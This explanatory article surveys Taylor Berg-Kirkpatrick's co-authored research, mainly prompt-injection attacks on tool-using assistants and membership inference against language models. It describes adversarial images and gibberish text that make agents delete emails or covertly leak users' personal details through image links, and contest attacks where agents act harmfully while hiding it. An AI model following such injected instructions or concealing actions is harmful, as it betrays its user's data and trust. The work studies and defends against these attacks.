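# Taylor Berg-Kirkpatrick's research on attacking language models and their memorization

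## Who Taylor Berg-Kirkpatrick is and what his security and privacy papers ask

Taylor Berg-Kirkpatrick is an associate professor of computer science at the University of California San Diego. He works on natural language processing, and most of his papers are not about security. Over the past several years, however, he has also co-written studies on two security and privacy problems with language models. An attacker can hide instructions in an image or a block of scrambled text that make a model use its tools against its user. Someone with access to a trained model can also sometimes work out whose documents it was trained on.

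### Career and main research

Berg-Kirkpatrick earned his PhD at UC Berkeley and was an assistant professor of language technologies at Carnegie Mellon University before moving to San Diego in 2018, according to his UC San Diego profile, *Taylor D. Berg-Kirkpatrick*. In 2022 the US National Science Foundation gave him a CAREER grant, its award for early-career faculty, to model how language evolves, according to the website of his lab, BergLab.

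The lab specialises in finding hidden structure in data that nobody has labelled. A program that reads an old cipher usually can't learn from solved examples, the way a spam filter learns from emails that people have already marked, so it has to start from a model of how the text could have come about. Berg-Kirkpatrick and his students build such probabilistic models for ciphers, handwriting, music and early printed books. In one project with colleagues at Carnegie Mellon, they identified the publishers of historical documents by tracking broken pieces of type, since a cracked letter leaves the same flaw on every page it prints.

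Some habits from this work carry over to the privacy papers. Danlu Chen, Jiahe Tian and colleagues (2024), whose cuneiform study appears in the ACL Anthology's listing *Taylor Berg-Kirkpatrick*, trained models to date clay tablets. Accuracy reached 84.42% on tablets from museum collections in the training data, but fell on tablets from other collections. Presumably some of the accuracy came from familiarity with the collections. A test of whether a text was in a model's training data can go wrong in the same way, by detecting the text's source instead.

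Taylor Berg-Kirkpatrick writes on his own page that his group studies large generative models scientifically, asking how they learn, how to control them and how they fail. His current interests are language models that scale in new ways, generated output that is guaranteed to be valid (such as code that runs), and the use of generative models to read archives that nobody can yet read. The recent project he lists first is *Parcae* (2026), on a language model that passes text through the same layers several times, which adds computation without adding parameters. His list of applications includes print shops, undeciphered scripts, music and audio, and ends with "the security of models once they begin to act as agents".

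Security is a small part of Berg-Kirkpatrick's work. His page in a computer science bibliography lists at least 165 papers from 2008 to 2025, and roughly a dozen, judging by their titles, concern security, privacy or crime. He has published in this area since at least 2017, when he co-wrote two papers on automated analysis of the online markets where cybercriminals trade. In 2021 he co-wrote a paper on training language models for both privacy and usefulness. *Victim as a Service* (2025) describes a system that poses as a potential scam victim. The system gives social media accounts a plausible history of likes and reposts, waits for scammers to write first, and then tries to keep them talking for a long time, using a consistent backstory and matching selfies.

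### Who did the work

Berg-Kirkpatrick writes on his page, "My students lead nearly all of this work," and the author lists support this. In this field, the first author of a paper usually did most of the work, and the last authors are usually senior researchers.

Niloofar Mireshghallah, who published earlier as Fatemehsadat Mireshghallah, led most of the privacy papers as a doctoral student in the lab. *Quantifying Privacy Risks of Masked Language Models Using Membership Inference Attacks* (Mireshghallah, Goyal and colleagues, 2022) tested whether an outsider can tell which medical notes a model was trained on. *Memorization in NLP Fine-tuning Methods* (Mireshghallah, Uniyal and colleagues, 2022) examined what a model retains from fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset. Mireshghallah's 2023 thesis was titled "Auditing and Mitigating Safety Risks in Large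 Language Models", so this research programme was at least as much Mireshghallah's as Berg-Kirkpatrick's. Mireshghallah went on to the University of Washington and is now on the faculty at Carnegie Mellon.

One of the main privacy papers has a first author from outside the lab, Justus Mattern, who was then at RWTH Aachen in Germany. *Membership Inference Attacks against Language Models via Neighbourhood Comparison* (Mattern, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2023) presents a membership test that needs no second model trained on similar data. Mattern and Mireshghallah also worked together on a study of how small models detect machine-written text.

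Outside specialists helped with the privacy papers. Reza Shokri of the National University of Singapore, the last author on the medical-notes paper, had earlier helped introduce membership inference attacks on machine learning models. David Evans, a computer security researcher at the University of Virginia, co-wrote the fine-tuning study. The Berg-Kirkpatrick group's contribution was partly mathematical, and the medical-notes paper is the clearest case of the lab using its main research in its security work. The paper attacks masked language models, which fill in blanks in a sentence and provide no easy way to compute the probability of the whole sentence. Kartik Goyal, another of Berg-Kirkpatrick's former students, had already worked out with colleagues how to treat such a model as a probability distribution over whole sentences, and Mireshghallah and Goyal built the attack on that work.

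The two papers on tool attacks have a different set of co-authors, with Xiaohan Fu as first author of both. *Misusing Tools in Large Language Models With Visual Adversarial Examples* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) used doctored images, and *Imprompter* (2024) used mostly scrambled text. Fu, Zihan Wang and Shuheng Li are listed as equal contributors on the image paper. Both papers were also co-written by the security researcher Earlence Fernandes and the computer scientist Rajesh Gupta, both of UC San Diego. Gupta has since become dean of the university's school of data science and computing. In October 2026 the school helped to launch a centre that will study the alignment and independent evaluation of AI agents, with $1 million over three years, as Tiffany Fox reported in *UC San Diego Launches Center for Principled Agentic Intelligence*. Berg-Kirkpatrick is not among the named leaders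 of the centre's first two initiatives.

Berg-Kirkpatrick seems to have made no public statement on AI risk or policy, so the evidence for his views is his papers, most of which other people led. BergLab's news page lists one interview, a 2019 episode of the podcast *NLP Highlights* about the transcription and printing of historical documents. His page on the conference-video site Underline lists 14 presentations, apparently all of research papers.

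### How a model scores a text

Nearly everything in these papers starts from one number. A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Loss measures how badly those predictions fit a given text. For a text of n tokens it is the average of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that did in fact come next:

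loss = −(1/n) × [log p(token 1) + log p(token 2 | token 1) + … + log p(token n | all earlier tokens)]

The loss is low if the model gives each word in "the cat sat on the mat" a high probability. The same words in scrambled order, "mat the on sat cat the", get a higher loss.

Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so it measures the same quantity on another scale. A perplexity of 30 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it had to choose among 30 equally likely ones. Mattern and colleagues report that GPT-2, a small OpenAI model released in 2019, had a perplexity of 56.8 on news summaries and 200.3 on tweets before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on each kind of text, the figures on texts held back from training fell to 30.0 and 84.7. Tweets were still much harder to predict than news, so any interpretation of a low loss has to allow for how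 easy the text is to predict.

Both kinds of attack use the model's loss. In the privacy papers, the attacker has a text and checks whether the model's loss on it is suspiciously low. In the tool papers, the attacker chooses an output and searches for an input that makes the model's loss on that output low.

### Tools, agents and two kinds of attacker

A language model on its own only produces text. To let it act, developers connect it to software that detects tool calls, which are pieces of text in a fixed format, and carries them out. For example, a model asked about the weather in Lima might write a line containing the name of a weather service and the word "Lima". The software then runs the query and returns the answer to the model. An agent is a language model connected to tools in this way, such as an assistant that can read a user's inbox and send replies.

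This arrangement is vulnerable because the software acts on any well-formed tool call, regardless of what led the model to write it. Anyone who can steer the model's text can therefore use the user's tools with the user's permissions.

Either the user or a third party might want to steer the model. In jailbreaking, the user is the attacker, and might talk a chatbot into giving weapon-making instructions that its developer trained it to withhold. In prompt injection, the user is innocent and the instructions come from a third party. For example, a user might ask an assistant to summarise a web page that contains a hidden instruction to forward the user's last ten emails to a stranger. *Imprompter* and the earlier image paper deal with attacks on an innocent user.

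A jailbreaker sees every reply and can keep trying until something works, while a prompt injector often gets only one chance, inside someone else's conversation, and doesn't want the victim to notice. But safety training is less of an obstacle for the injector, because developers teach models to refuse requests that look harmful, and opening a web address or sending an email looks like ordinary work.

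A prompt injection can be a plain English sentence, but the Fu papers use adversarial examples, which are harder to spot. These are inputs that the attacker computes by optimization. For example, an attacker might start with a holiday photo and a tool call they want the model to write. The attacker measures the model's loss on that tool call when the photo is the input, works out which small changes to the pixels would lower the loss, makes them, and repeats. If this works, the result still looks like a holiday photo to a person, but the model responds to it by writing the tool call. Text requires a different search because words can't be changed by tiny amounts, and the resulting strings tend to look like gibberish.

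The attacker needs the model's parameters to compute changes in this way. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, but an attacker generally can't get those of a company's private model. Researchers are therefore interested in transfer, which is when an attack computed on one model also works on another. An image that works on a commercial product threatens far more people than one that works only on the copy on the attacker's own computer.

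### Memorization and how to measure it

A model trained on hospital notes should learn how doctors write. It will then assign a low loss to common phrases such as "patient denies chest pain", which doesn't threaten any patient's privacy. Memorization is the retention of particular training examples beyond what the model learned about such texts in general. If the model also assigns an unusually low loss to one patient's name, dose and admission date, it has probably memorized that patient's note.

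*Bob's Confetti* (2025), also co-written by Berg-Kirkpatrick, tests music generators with lyrics rewritten as nonsense that sounds like the original. The title phrase replaces "mom's spaghetti" in a rewrite of Eminem's "Lose Yourself". The rewritten lyrics could still make the generators reproduce memorized songs, and rap and pop were the most vulnerable to this.

For text, the usual measure is membership inference, deciding from a model's behaviour whether a given text was in its training data. Mireshghallah and colleagues set it up as a game in which a coin toss decides whether a text is drawn from the training set or from the wider population of similar texts. The attacker sees the text, may query the model, and has to say which source it came from. Many attackers also use a reference model, a second model that shows how likely the text would be if the target model had never trained on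 it.

Membership in the training set can itself be a secret, even though the attacker must already have the text. If a clinic trained a model only on the notes of its HIV patients, anyone who could show that a person's note was in the training set would learn that person's diagnosis. Fine-tuning makes such cases more likely, because the large collections used for a model's first training are mostly public, whereas fine-tuning sets are small and can be very private, as Mireshghallah and colleagues argue in the fine-tuning paper.

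A membership test scores each text and flags it as training data if the score passes a threshold. The true positive rate is the share of texts in the training data that the test flags, and the false positive rate is the share of other texts that it flags. If a test flags 800 of 1,000 notes that were in the training data and 100 of 1,000 that were not, its true positive rate is 80% and its false positive rate is 10%, and loosening the threshold would raise both.

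Those rates are less useful to an attacker when members are rare. Suppose the 1,000 training notes sit among 100,000 candidates. The same test now flags 800 members and 9,900 non-members, so it is wrong about more than nine in ten of the notes it flags. A stricter threshold that caught only 20% of members, with a false positive rate of 0.1%, would flag 200 members and 99 non-members, which is far more useful to someone who wants to be sure about a particular person. For this reason, Mattern and colleagues report how many members their test catches at false positive rates of 1%, 0.1% and 0.01%. They also repeat a warning from the security researcher Nicholas Carlini and others that simple tests based on loss owe most of their accuracy to recognising non-members, which does little harm to anyone's privacy.

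AUC, or "area under the curve", summarizes a test's performance across all thresholds in one number. The curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold changes. AUC is also the probability that the test ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so with an AUC of 0.75, a random training note outranks a random outside note three times in four. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect test scores 1. Because AUC covers all thresholds, including lax ones that no careful attacker would use, two tests with the same AUC can perform very differently at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

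## Images and scrambled text that make a model misuse its tools

### A picture that triggers a tool call

In October 2023, Fu and colleagues set out to compute pictures that would make an AI assistant misuse its tools. For example, a stranger could post such a picture online and invite people to ask their assistants about it. A user who did so would get a sensible description, but after it the model would also write a tool call that deletes the user's emails. The software would carry out the call and hide it from view.

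Their loss balances three aims. It falls as the model becomes more likely to write the attacker's tool call and to give the reply it would have given to the original picture. It rises with the size of the change to the pixels, since a bigger change makes the tampering easier to see, though it also makes the tool call easier to force. The reply could drift somewhat, because people accept many different answers as natural, but the tool call had to be free of errors, because the software ignores a malformed call and the user then sees a line of stray code. The researchers also optimized each picture against many questions at once, since an attacker can't choose what the victim will ask.

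They tested the attack on one open model that accepts images, LLaMA Adapter, with three pictures and five goals. The easier goals were to delete the user's emails, send a short email and send a longer one containing a link. The harder ones were to book a ticket and leak the user's words through a web address.

The paper's abstract reports a success rate of about 98%, but this describes only the better results. For the three easier goals, the model wrote a well-formed call in 86 to 100% of cases when the question was about the picture, and in 31 to 78% when it was about something else. For the two harder goals, the ranges were 0 to 46% and 0 to 27%, and one of the three pictures never worked for either goal. A well-formed call can also have the wrong contents. With one picture, 86% of the attempts to send the longer email produced a well-formed call, but none of these calls contained exactly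 what the attacker had specified.

These figures also come from the best of three runs of each optimization. The researchers kept the best image because runs that differed only in their random starting point could end in near-perfect success or complete failure. That choice is reasonable, since an attacker would do the same, but the results don't show how often a single run works.

The abstract also goes too far in calling the effect on the conversation not noticeable. Three computer science students judged whether replies were natural and reasonable. Their approval fell from 48% to 37% for questions about the picture and from 86% to 77% for other questions. When GPT-4 saw one reply from an attacked conversation among three clean ones, it picked out the attacked reply 83% of the time for picture questions and 69% for the others, compared with 25% for guessing. A victim, though, sees only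 one reply and has nothing to compare it with. The model was also already bad at discussing pictures, as the 48% approval shows, so an odd answer would not have alarmed anyone.

Fu and colleagues needed access to the model's parameters and did not test whether their images worked on other models. Much of the research on attacking models that accept images now doesn't require that access. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) lists 65 studies with various aims. Of these, 36 assumed an attacker who could only query the model, and 16 assumed one with full access.

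### Harm to one user's intentions

In the 2023 paper, Fu and colleagues also argue that a model can be aligned in the usual sense and still act against a particular user. Safety training mostly covers values that nearly everyone shares, and deleting an inbox violates none of them. The same tool call could be exactly what one user wants and a disaster for another. To catch this, a developer would need detailed information about the user's intentions, which is generally unavailable during training. They recommend strict authorization for a model's access to tools as a minimum defence.

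This argument seems right about training that targets harmful content, but it doesn't rule out other kinds of training as a defence. A developer can teach a model to give less weight to instructions in web pages and emails than to the user's own, which requires knowing only where an instruction came from. The argument is stronger when the user deliberately lets outside content decide what to do, for example by asking an assistant to deal with whatever an email requests.

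### Scrambled text that collects personal details

A year later, *Imprompter* moved from pictures to text and from a test model to real products. Its main attack is a block of text that looks like gibberish. When this text enters a conversation, the assistant picks out personal details the user has mentioned and sends them to the attacker.

The attack sends out the user's details through an image link. Many chat interfaces automatically load images from web addresses. If the model writes an image link whose address contains the user's name and phone number, loading the image sends both to the server's owner. Roman Samoilenko had already used this method to take data from ChatGPT conversations, as the programmer Simon Willison (2023) noted in *New prompt injection attack on ChatGPT web version*. OpenAI began to mitigate the problem in December 2023.

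The search method came from research on jailbreaking, where the attacker's target is usually a fixed opening phrase in which the model agrees to help. In *Imprompter* the correct output depends on the user, since one person's link should contain a passport number and another's an employer and a street address. The scrambled text therefore has to work as a general instruction to find the right words, copy them and put them into a valid web address. The format also has to be exact, but one wrong bracket barely changes a loss averaged over the whole output, so the researchers gave extra weight to the fixed characters that begin the tool call.

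Because the search needs a model's parameters, the researchers looked for products with a closely related open-weight model. They chose LeChat, the chatbot of the French company Mistral, and the Chinese chatbot ChatGLM. They computed their texts on Mistral Nemo and GLM-4-9B, assuming that the products ran similar models. They acknowledge that the texts may not work on products without a closely related open-weight model.

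The researchers tested the attack on LeChat with 25 conversations, once each, about matters such as job and visa applications. The model wrote a well-formed call every time. Of the terms it sent, 70.4% were personal data, and it captured 41.2% of the personal data in the conversations, or about three of the roughly seven items in a typical conversation. The abstract's figure of nearly 80% matches the precision on the researchers' own copy of Mistral Nemo (79.8%), not on LeChat. The 70.4% figure slightly understates the attack's precision, though, because the text was also meant to extract the subject of the conversation, and the scoring counted those terms as errors.

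ChatGLM was less predictable. With one attack text, 96% of its calls were well formed, but none contained anything useful because the model always sent a fragment of the attack text. With another, 34.7% of the extracted terms were personal data, and the model captured 63% of the personal data available. The researchers suspect ChatGLM ran a much larger model than the one they had optimized against.

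### How much the optimization added

An attacker could also write the instruction in English. The researchers tried one such instruction for each task, which allows a comparison with the attacks that took hours to compute. The table gives the share of conversations in which models running on the researchers' own machines wrote a well-formed tool call.

| Model and task | Plain instruction | Best optimized text |
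|---|---|---|
| Mistral Nemo, keywords through an image link | 86% | 90% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, keywords through a browser tool | 72.3% | 81.6% |
| GLM-4, keywords through a browser tool (two formats) | 32.3% and 63.6% | 92.4% and 87% |
| GLM-4, keywords through an image link | 0% | 89.6% |
| Mistral Nemo, personal details through an image link | 40% | 100% |
| GLM-4, personal details through an image link | 52% | 92% |

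The benefit of scrambled text varied by model and task. Mistral Nemo leaked keywords almost as reliably with plain English, but for personal details the scrambled text made a large difference. On LeChat, the plain instruction for personal details produced a valid call only 44% of the time. Those valid calls were more accurate than the ones from scrambled text, with 80.2% precision, and captured 48.2% of the personal data. If failed calls count as capturing nothing, the plain instruction obtained about 21% of the data overall, and the scrambled text obtained roughly twice as much. A practised attacker could probably have narrowed that gap by trying more than one wording.

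Willison (2024), in *This prompt can make an AI chatbot identify and extract personal details*, judged that the obfuscation was the new part of the work, which fits these figures. Obfuscation matters most when a person handles the text, and less when the text sits in an email or web page that only the assistant reads. People share useful prompts online, and someone who wouldn't paste in an instruction to send their passport number to a stranger might paste in a string of symbols that supposedly improves a CV.

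The *Imprompter* team also returned to images, using six altered pictures to make PaliGemma, a small Google model, leak conversation keywords through well-formed tool calls 82 to 88% of the time. In the 2023 paper, attacks with a similar goal succeeded at most 34% of the time. But the new pictures were more visibly altered, scoring 0.58 to 0.79 for similarity to the original, compared with 0.87 to 0.94 in the earlier paper, on a standard measure where identical pictures score 1. The team had not tried to keep the changes small, and tested these pictures only on its own machines.

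### What Mistral fixed

On 9 September 2024, the researchers told Mistral about the attack. The company rated it medium severity and stopped LeChat from displaying external images on 13 September. The researchers confirmed that this worked. They contacted the ChatGLM team on 18 September and had to try several channels. By the time the paper appeared in October, that team had only just said it was working on the problem.

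Mistral's change blocked the route through which the data had leaked. Willison wrote that all chat interfaces should lock down images in this way, and it is a good fix for a chatbot that can do little else. But it doesn't stop a model from following hidden instructions, and an agent with more tools has more ways to send data out. An undated notice, 0DIN's *Mistral LeChat Data Exfiltration via Email Embedded Indirect Prompt Injection*, describes another leak, in which instructions inside an email made LeChat send conversation data to an attacker's web address.

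Some products have remained vulnerable to data theft through images. Willison (2026) described an attack on the email assistant Superhuman AI, which blocked images from most websites but allowed them from a Google domain. That domain also hosts Google Forms, which stores data included in a web address. One malicious email could therefore make the assistant send the contents of dozens of others, including financial and medical ones, to an attacker's form. Superhuman issued a fix.

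### Fewer tools and perplexity filters

*Imprompter* discusses two broader defences, one of which is to give an assistant very few tools. Meta did this at the time. Its chatbot searched only a fixed set of websites, and its software deleted any web address the model wrote. This works, but an assistant that can't open a link or send an email is much less useful, and the researchers doubted that companies would accept that for long.

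A filter could instead reject text with high perplexity. On Llama 3.1 70B, ordinary prose scores below 10, while the optimized texts scored between about 1,900 and 57,000. The researchers object that others have built unreadable prompts with low perplexity, and that some harmless, automatically tuned prompts score high. A bigger problem may be that the plain-English instructions scored only between 110 and 616, so a filter set at 1,000 would have stopped every reported scrambled text but none of the plain ones. On Mistral Nemo, the plain instruction for leaking keywords worked almost as well as the scrambled text.

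### How exposed agents are now

Later attacks have not needed gibberish. In *Invitation Is All You Need!* (2025), researchers put an instruction in the title of a calendar invitation. When the victim asked Google's Gemini assistant to read out the week's events, the assistant deleted one of them. According to *CoDeL* (2026), researchers have demonstrated prompt injection through every channel through which agents receive outside content, including the screenshots some agents use to operate a computer.

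Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) tested the search method behind *Imprompter* in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*. They placed optimized gibberish around a readable instruction and compared it with fluent injections that another language model wrote and revised after seeing how the agent responded. On 80 combinations of user task and attacker goal, the best gibberish attack on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, succeeded 24.1% of the time, while the best fluent attack succeeded 45.2% of the time. Access to the model's parameters helped little, since choosing replacement tokens at random worked about as well as using the model's gradients.

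Their transfer results help explain why *Imprompter* worked on LeChat. Gibberish computed on Qwen3-4B succeeded roughly 22 to 36% of the time on larger Qwen models, but less than 2% of the time on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The method is therefore a far greater threat to products whose models have a closely related open-weight model. Fluent attacks revised against GPT-5 itself succeeded in 4.7% of trials, although across four separate attempts at least one trial succeeded for 30% of the task combinations.

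Xiaohan Fu, the first author of both attack papers, was later a lead contributor to a much larger test that did not involve Berg-Kirkpatrick. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), by Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, reports on a public contest in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 leading models. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out the harmful action and gave no sign of it in its reply. Attacks succeeded against every model, from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

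Those rates are hard to convert into everyday risk. Contestants could see the whole conversation before writing their attack, which real attackers rarely can, and the models date from 2025. But the rates also include every clumsy attempt. When the organisers reran successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. Attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 also succeeded 44 to 81% of the time on the other models. Someone who finds a good attack on a strong model can therefore reuse it widely, without the optimization that the 2024 attack required.

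The contest's demand for concealment continues an aim of Fu and colleagues, who tried in 2023 to keep the model's reply natural. *What Did You Do Behind My Back?!* also accounts for concealment, separating successful attacks that the agent reports to the user from those that leave no trace in its answer. This is a sensible change to the usual measure, because a user who reads that the assistant has emailed a stranger can at least respond.

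### Which defences have held up

Many defences do well on the usual tests but fail when someone attacks them specifically, because the tests rely on a fixed list of injections and a filter can learn to recognise those without recognising others. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite injections after seeing only whether earlier versions had worked. PIGuard, a classifier built to detect injections, had blocked every attack on the fixed list when it protected an agent running GPT-4o-mini, but 28% of the rewritten attacks succeeded. Most of the ten defences they tested either let attacks through or made the agent considerably worse at its job.

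The better results come from rules outside the model. Progent, for example, checks each tool call against a policy and blocks any that the policy does not allow, whatever text prompted the call. Five defences had almost completely stopped the fixed attacks on GPT-4o-mini, and Ma and colleagues' rewriting made attacks more successful against all of them except Progent. In the tests for *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026), Progent cut attack success from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack designed by hand to defeat it succeeded 2.6% of the time. By comparison, earlier researchers' attacks had succeeded more than 90% of the time against twelve defences that work inside the model. One handmade attack is a weak test, but its low success rate, together with Ma and colleagues' result, supports the 2023 advice to control access to tools.

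Training has improved too. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained two models on a more varied set of simulated attacks. None of six adaptive attacks succeeded more than 10% of the time, and the averages for the two models were 2.92% and 3.75%. But the attackers could only query the model, and the defence's developers ran the tests, so it still needs testing by outside researchers, who broke earlier defences.

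Rules outside the model have a different weakness. They need a clear statement of what the user wants. If the user asks an agent to pay a named person $40, software can check the recipient and the amount. But if the user asks it to pay the bill in an attached file, the account number comes from the file, which an attacker may have written. Ma and colleagues found that attacks succeeded far more often when the user named no action and told the agent to follow any instructions in the content. In that case, a policy has no narrower intention to enforce, so the gap that Fu and colleagues identified in alignment training also limits the defence they recommended.

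## Testing whether a text was in a model's training data

A language model may give a text a low loss because it memorized the text, or because the text is easy to predict. Suppose a model was not trained on the sentence "Thank you for your email" and gives it a loss of 1.5. A less predictable sentence from its training data, "The ferry leaves from the slate pier at noon", has a loss of 2.1. A test that flags low losses would wrongly flag the first sentence and miss the second.

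The test then changes one word at a time in each sentence and measures the loss on these near-copies. The near-copies of the thank-you note average 1.55, only 0.05 above the original. Those of the ferry sentence average 2.9, which is 0.8 above the original, so the model assigns the original a much higher probability than it assigns to sentences that should be about as predictable. The larger gap correctly identifies the ferry sentence as the one from the training data.

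The two main membership papers Berg-Kirkpatrick co-wrote both make this kind of comparison. Mireshghallah and colleagues compare the target model with a reference model, and Mattern and colleagues compare the text with near-copies of it.

### Masked language models and hospital notes

Mireshghallah and colleagues attacked masked language models, of which Google's BERT is the best known. These models learn to predict hidden tokens, about 15% of each passage, from the words on both sides.

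For an ordinary language model, multiplying the probabilities of successive tokens gives the probability of the whole sentence. This doesn't work for a masked model. The model can give the probability of "chest" next to "pain" and of "pain" next to "chest", but multiplying the two counts the link between the words twice, and the results for all possible sentences may not add up to 1. Earlier attackers used only the model's loss on the hidden words, and some concluded that masked models leak very little.

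Goyal, Dyer and Berg-Kirkpatrick had shown in 2022 how to treat a masked model as an energy-based model. Such a model gives each sentence s a number E(s), its energy, which is lower for likelier sentences. The probability of the sentence is then

p(s) = e^(−E(s)) / Z

where Z is the sum of e^(−E) over every possible sentence. Nobody can compute Z, because there are far too many sentences, but an attacker who compares two models doesn't need it:

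log [p_reference(s) / p_target(s)] = E_target(s) − E_reference(s) + (log Z_target − log Z_reference)

The part in brackets is unknown, but it is the same for every sentence, so it shifts all the scores equally and doesn't change their order. The attacker can allow for it when choosing a threshold and use the target model's energy minus the reference model's as the score. If this score is low enough, the test flags the sentence as training data.

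To estimate the energy, the researchers hid a random 15% of the tokens, added up the negative log probabilities of the correct ones, and averaged the result over ten random selections. Earlier attackers had used nearly the same loss. The improvement over their attacks came from subtracting one model's loss from the other's, which the energy-based view justifies.

Their main target was ClinicalBERT, which other researchers had trained on about 1.2 million records of 46,520 patients from the MIMIC-III hospital collection. The reference model was trained on biomedical texts instead. Using it raised AUC from 0.66 to 0.90. At a false positive rate of 10%, the share of training passages the test caught (its recall) rose from 15.6% to 79.2%. At a rate of 1%, recall rose from 1.1% to 60.4%.

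Pooling all of a patient's passages gave an AUC of 0.992 for deciding whether that patient was in the training data. But loss alone reached 0.915 on this task, and there were only 89 comparison patients. A well-matched reference model mattered less than one might expect, since general-purpose BERT still gave an AUC of 0.883 on single passages.

The researchers also tried non-members from a different collection of medical notes, i2b2. Plain loss then appeared to work much better, with an AUC of 0.81 for single passages and a perfect score for patients. The model had not memorized any more than before, but the outside notes were presumably harder for it to predict because they came from another source. The main results avoid this problem because members and non-members both came from MIMIC-III.

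The test's AUC rose to 0.96 on a version of ClinicalBERT whose training passages each began with the patient's name. The researchers attribute the rise to names making passages harder to predict. But the passages from outside the training data had no names attached, so the test may partly have detected this difference in format.

### Comparing a text with its near-copies

A good reference model needs text that resembles the training data, and an attacker may not be able to find any if the data are private. Mattern and colleagues therefore replaced the reference model with altered copies of the text. They used BERT to suggest substitutes for one word at a time. If BERT sees only a gap in "The movie was [gap]", it may turn "great" into "bad", so they left the original word in place but blurred the model's internal representation of it. They kept the 100 most plausible variants and flagged a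 text x as training data if

L(x) − (1/n) × [L(x₁) + … + L(xₙ)] < γ

Here L is the target model's loss, x₁ to xₙ are the variants, and γ is the threshold. In the invented example, a threshold of −0.5 would flag the ferry sentence but not the thank-you note.

They fine-tuned the 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2 on news summaries and, separately, on tweets and Wikipedia excerpts. The realistic reference models were trained on similar material, such as other categories of news. The ideal one was trained on other texts from the same collection, which few attackers could get. The table gives the best realistic reference model in each column.

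| Test | News: members found at 1% false positives | Twitter: members found at 1% false positives | News: AUC | Twitter: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain loss | 3.50% | 2.08% | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Best realistic reference model | 4.91% | 6.61% | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Near-copies | 8.29% | 7.35% | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Ideal reference model | 18.90% | 13.90% | 0.94 | 0.89 |

Comparing a text with near-copies clearly works better than using its loss alone. The method's advantage over realistic reference models is less certain, because one of those models had a higher AUC on Twitter. The abstract's claim that the method is competitive with attacks that have perfect knowledge of the training data's distribution is generous. At a false positive rate of 1%, it found less than half as many news summaries as the ideal reference model did, and on Wikipedia it found only 2.32% of the training texts, compared with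 11.70% for the ideal model. At a rate of 0.01%, it did better than the ideal model on news, finding 0.29% compared with 0.16%, but that threshold allows only six false positives among the 60,000 non-members.

The method also needs many near-copies of each text. With five, it found 2.98% of the news summaries, fewer than using loss alone, so an attacker has to run the model about a hundred times for each text.

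The reliability of a flag again depends on how rare members are. The test finds 8.29% of members at a 1% false positive rate, so it misses more than nine in ten regardless of their share of the pool. About 89% of the flagged texts are members if members make up half the pool, but under 1% are if only one text in a thousand is a member.

### Differential privacy as a defence

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much any one record can affect the result of training. Take two datasets, D and D′, that differ in a single record. Training is differentially private if, for every set S of possible models,

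P(training on D gives a model in S) ≤ e^ε × P(training on D′ gives a model in S) + δ

A smaller ε (epsilon) means stronger privacy, and δ is a tiny allowance for failure. In practice, the training software limits how much each example can affect each update and adds random noise, which usually makes the model somewhat worse.

The definition also limits every possible membership test. A test's true positive rate can be at most e^ε times its false positive rate, plus δ. With an epsilon of 1, no test can identify more than about 2.7% of members at a false positive rate of 1%. With an epsilon of 10, the multiplier is about 22,000, so the formula sets no limit at that false positive rate.

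Mattern and colleagues found that training GPT-2 with differential privacy at an epsilon of 10 cut detection of news summaries from 8.29% to 1.52%, close to the 1% expected from guessing. This is good evidence that the added noise stopped their attack. A stronger attack might still succeed, because that epsilon gives only a weak mathematical guarantee.

### Near-chance results on pretraining data

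*Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024), which Mireshghallah co-authored, tested large models on their pretraining data, the huge, mostly public collection used for a model's first training. Neither of the two papers above did this. The study tried five tests on Pythia, a family of open models with up to 12 billion parameters whose developers published the training data. On the largest model and the whole collection, the test using near-copies had an AUC of 0.511 and the test using a reference model had 0.558, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

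One likely reason is that developers usually make only about one pass over pretraining data, so each text has little effect on the model. The earlier successes that Duan and colleagues cite, including the one on hospital notes, involved more than ten passes. They also found that AUC rose with the number of passes.

Another obstacle is that texts overlap. On average, about a third of the seven-word sequences in unseen Wikipedia articles also appeared somewhere in Pythia's training data, so the model had been trained on parts of many "unseen" texts. The researchers also replaced one random token in each of a set of training texts and ran a reference-model test on the results. With its threshold set to wrongly flag 10% of unseen texts, the test flagged fewer than 1% of the altered ones. This is correct by the usual definition, which counts an altered text as a non-member, but the text still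 contains almost everything in the original, including any private details. Two papers from 2026, *Pop Quiz Attack* and *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective*, still describe scale and overlap as obstacles.

### Tests that detect dates

Some studies had reported much better results on pretraining data, with AUCs of about 0.8. The researchers usually didn't know exactly what was in the training data, so they treated older texts as members and texts published after the model's training as non-members. A test can then score well by separating older writing from newer writing. Duan and colleagues showed this by swapping in newer Wikipedia articles as non-members, which raised the reference test's AUC from 0.579 to 0.796 on the same model.

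Other researchers went further and predicted membership without querying the model at all. In *Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs are Rushing Nowhere*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) trained a simple classifier on word counts alone. On WikiMIA, a widely used benchmark of Wikipedia passages, it separated members from non-members with an AUC of 0.99, mostly by using years such as 2022 and 2023. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) did the same on eight benchmarks in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* and beat the best published attacks. On WikiMIA, at a false positive rate of 5%, their classifier identified 94.7% of members, compared with 43.2% for the best published attack.

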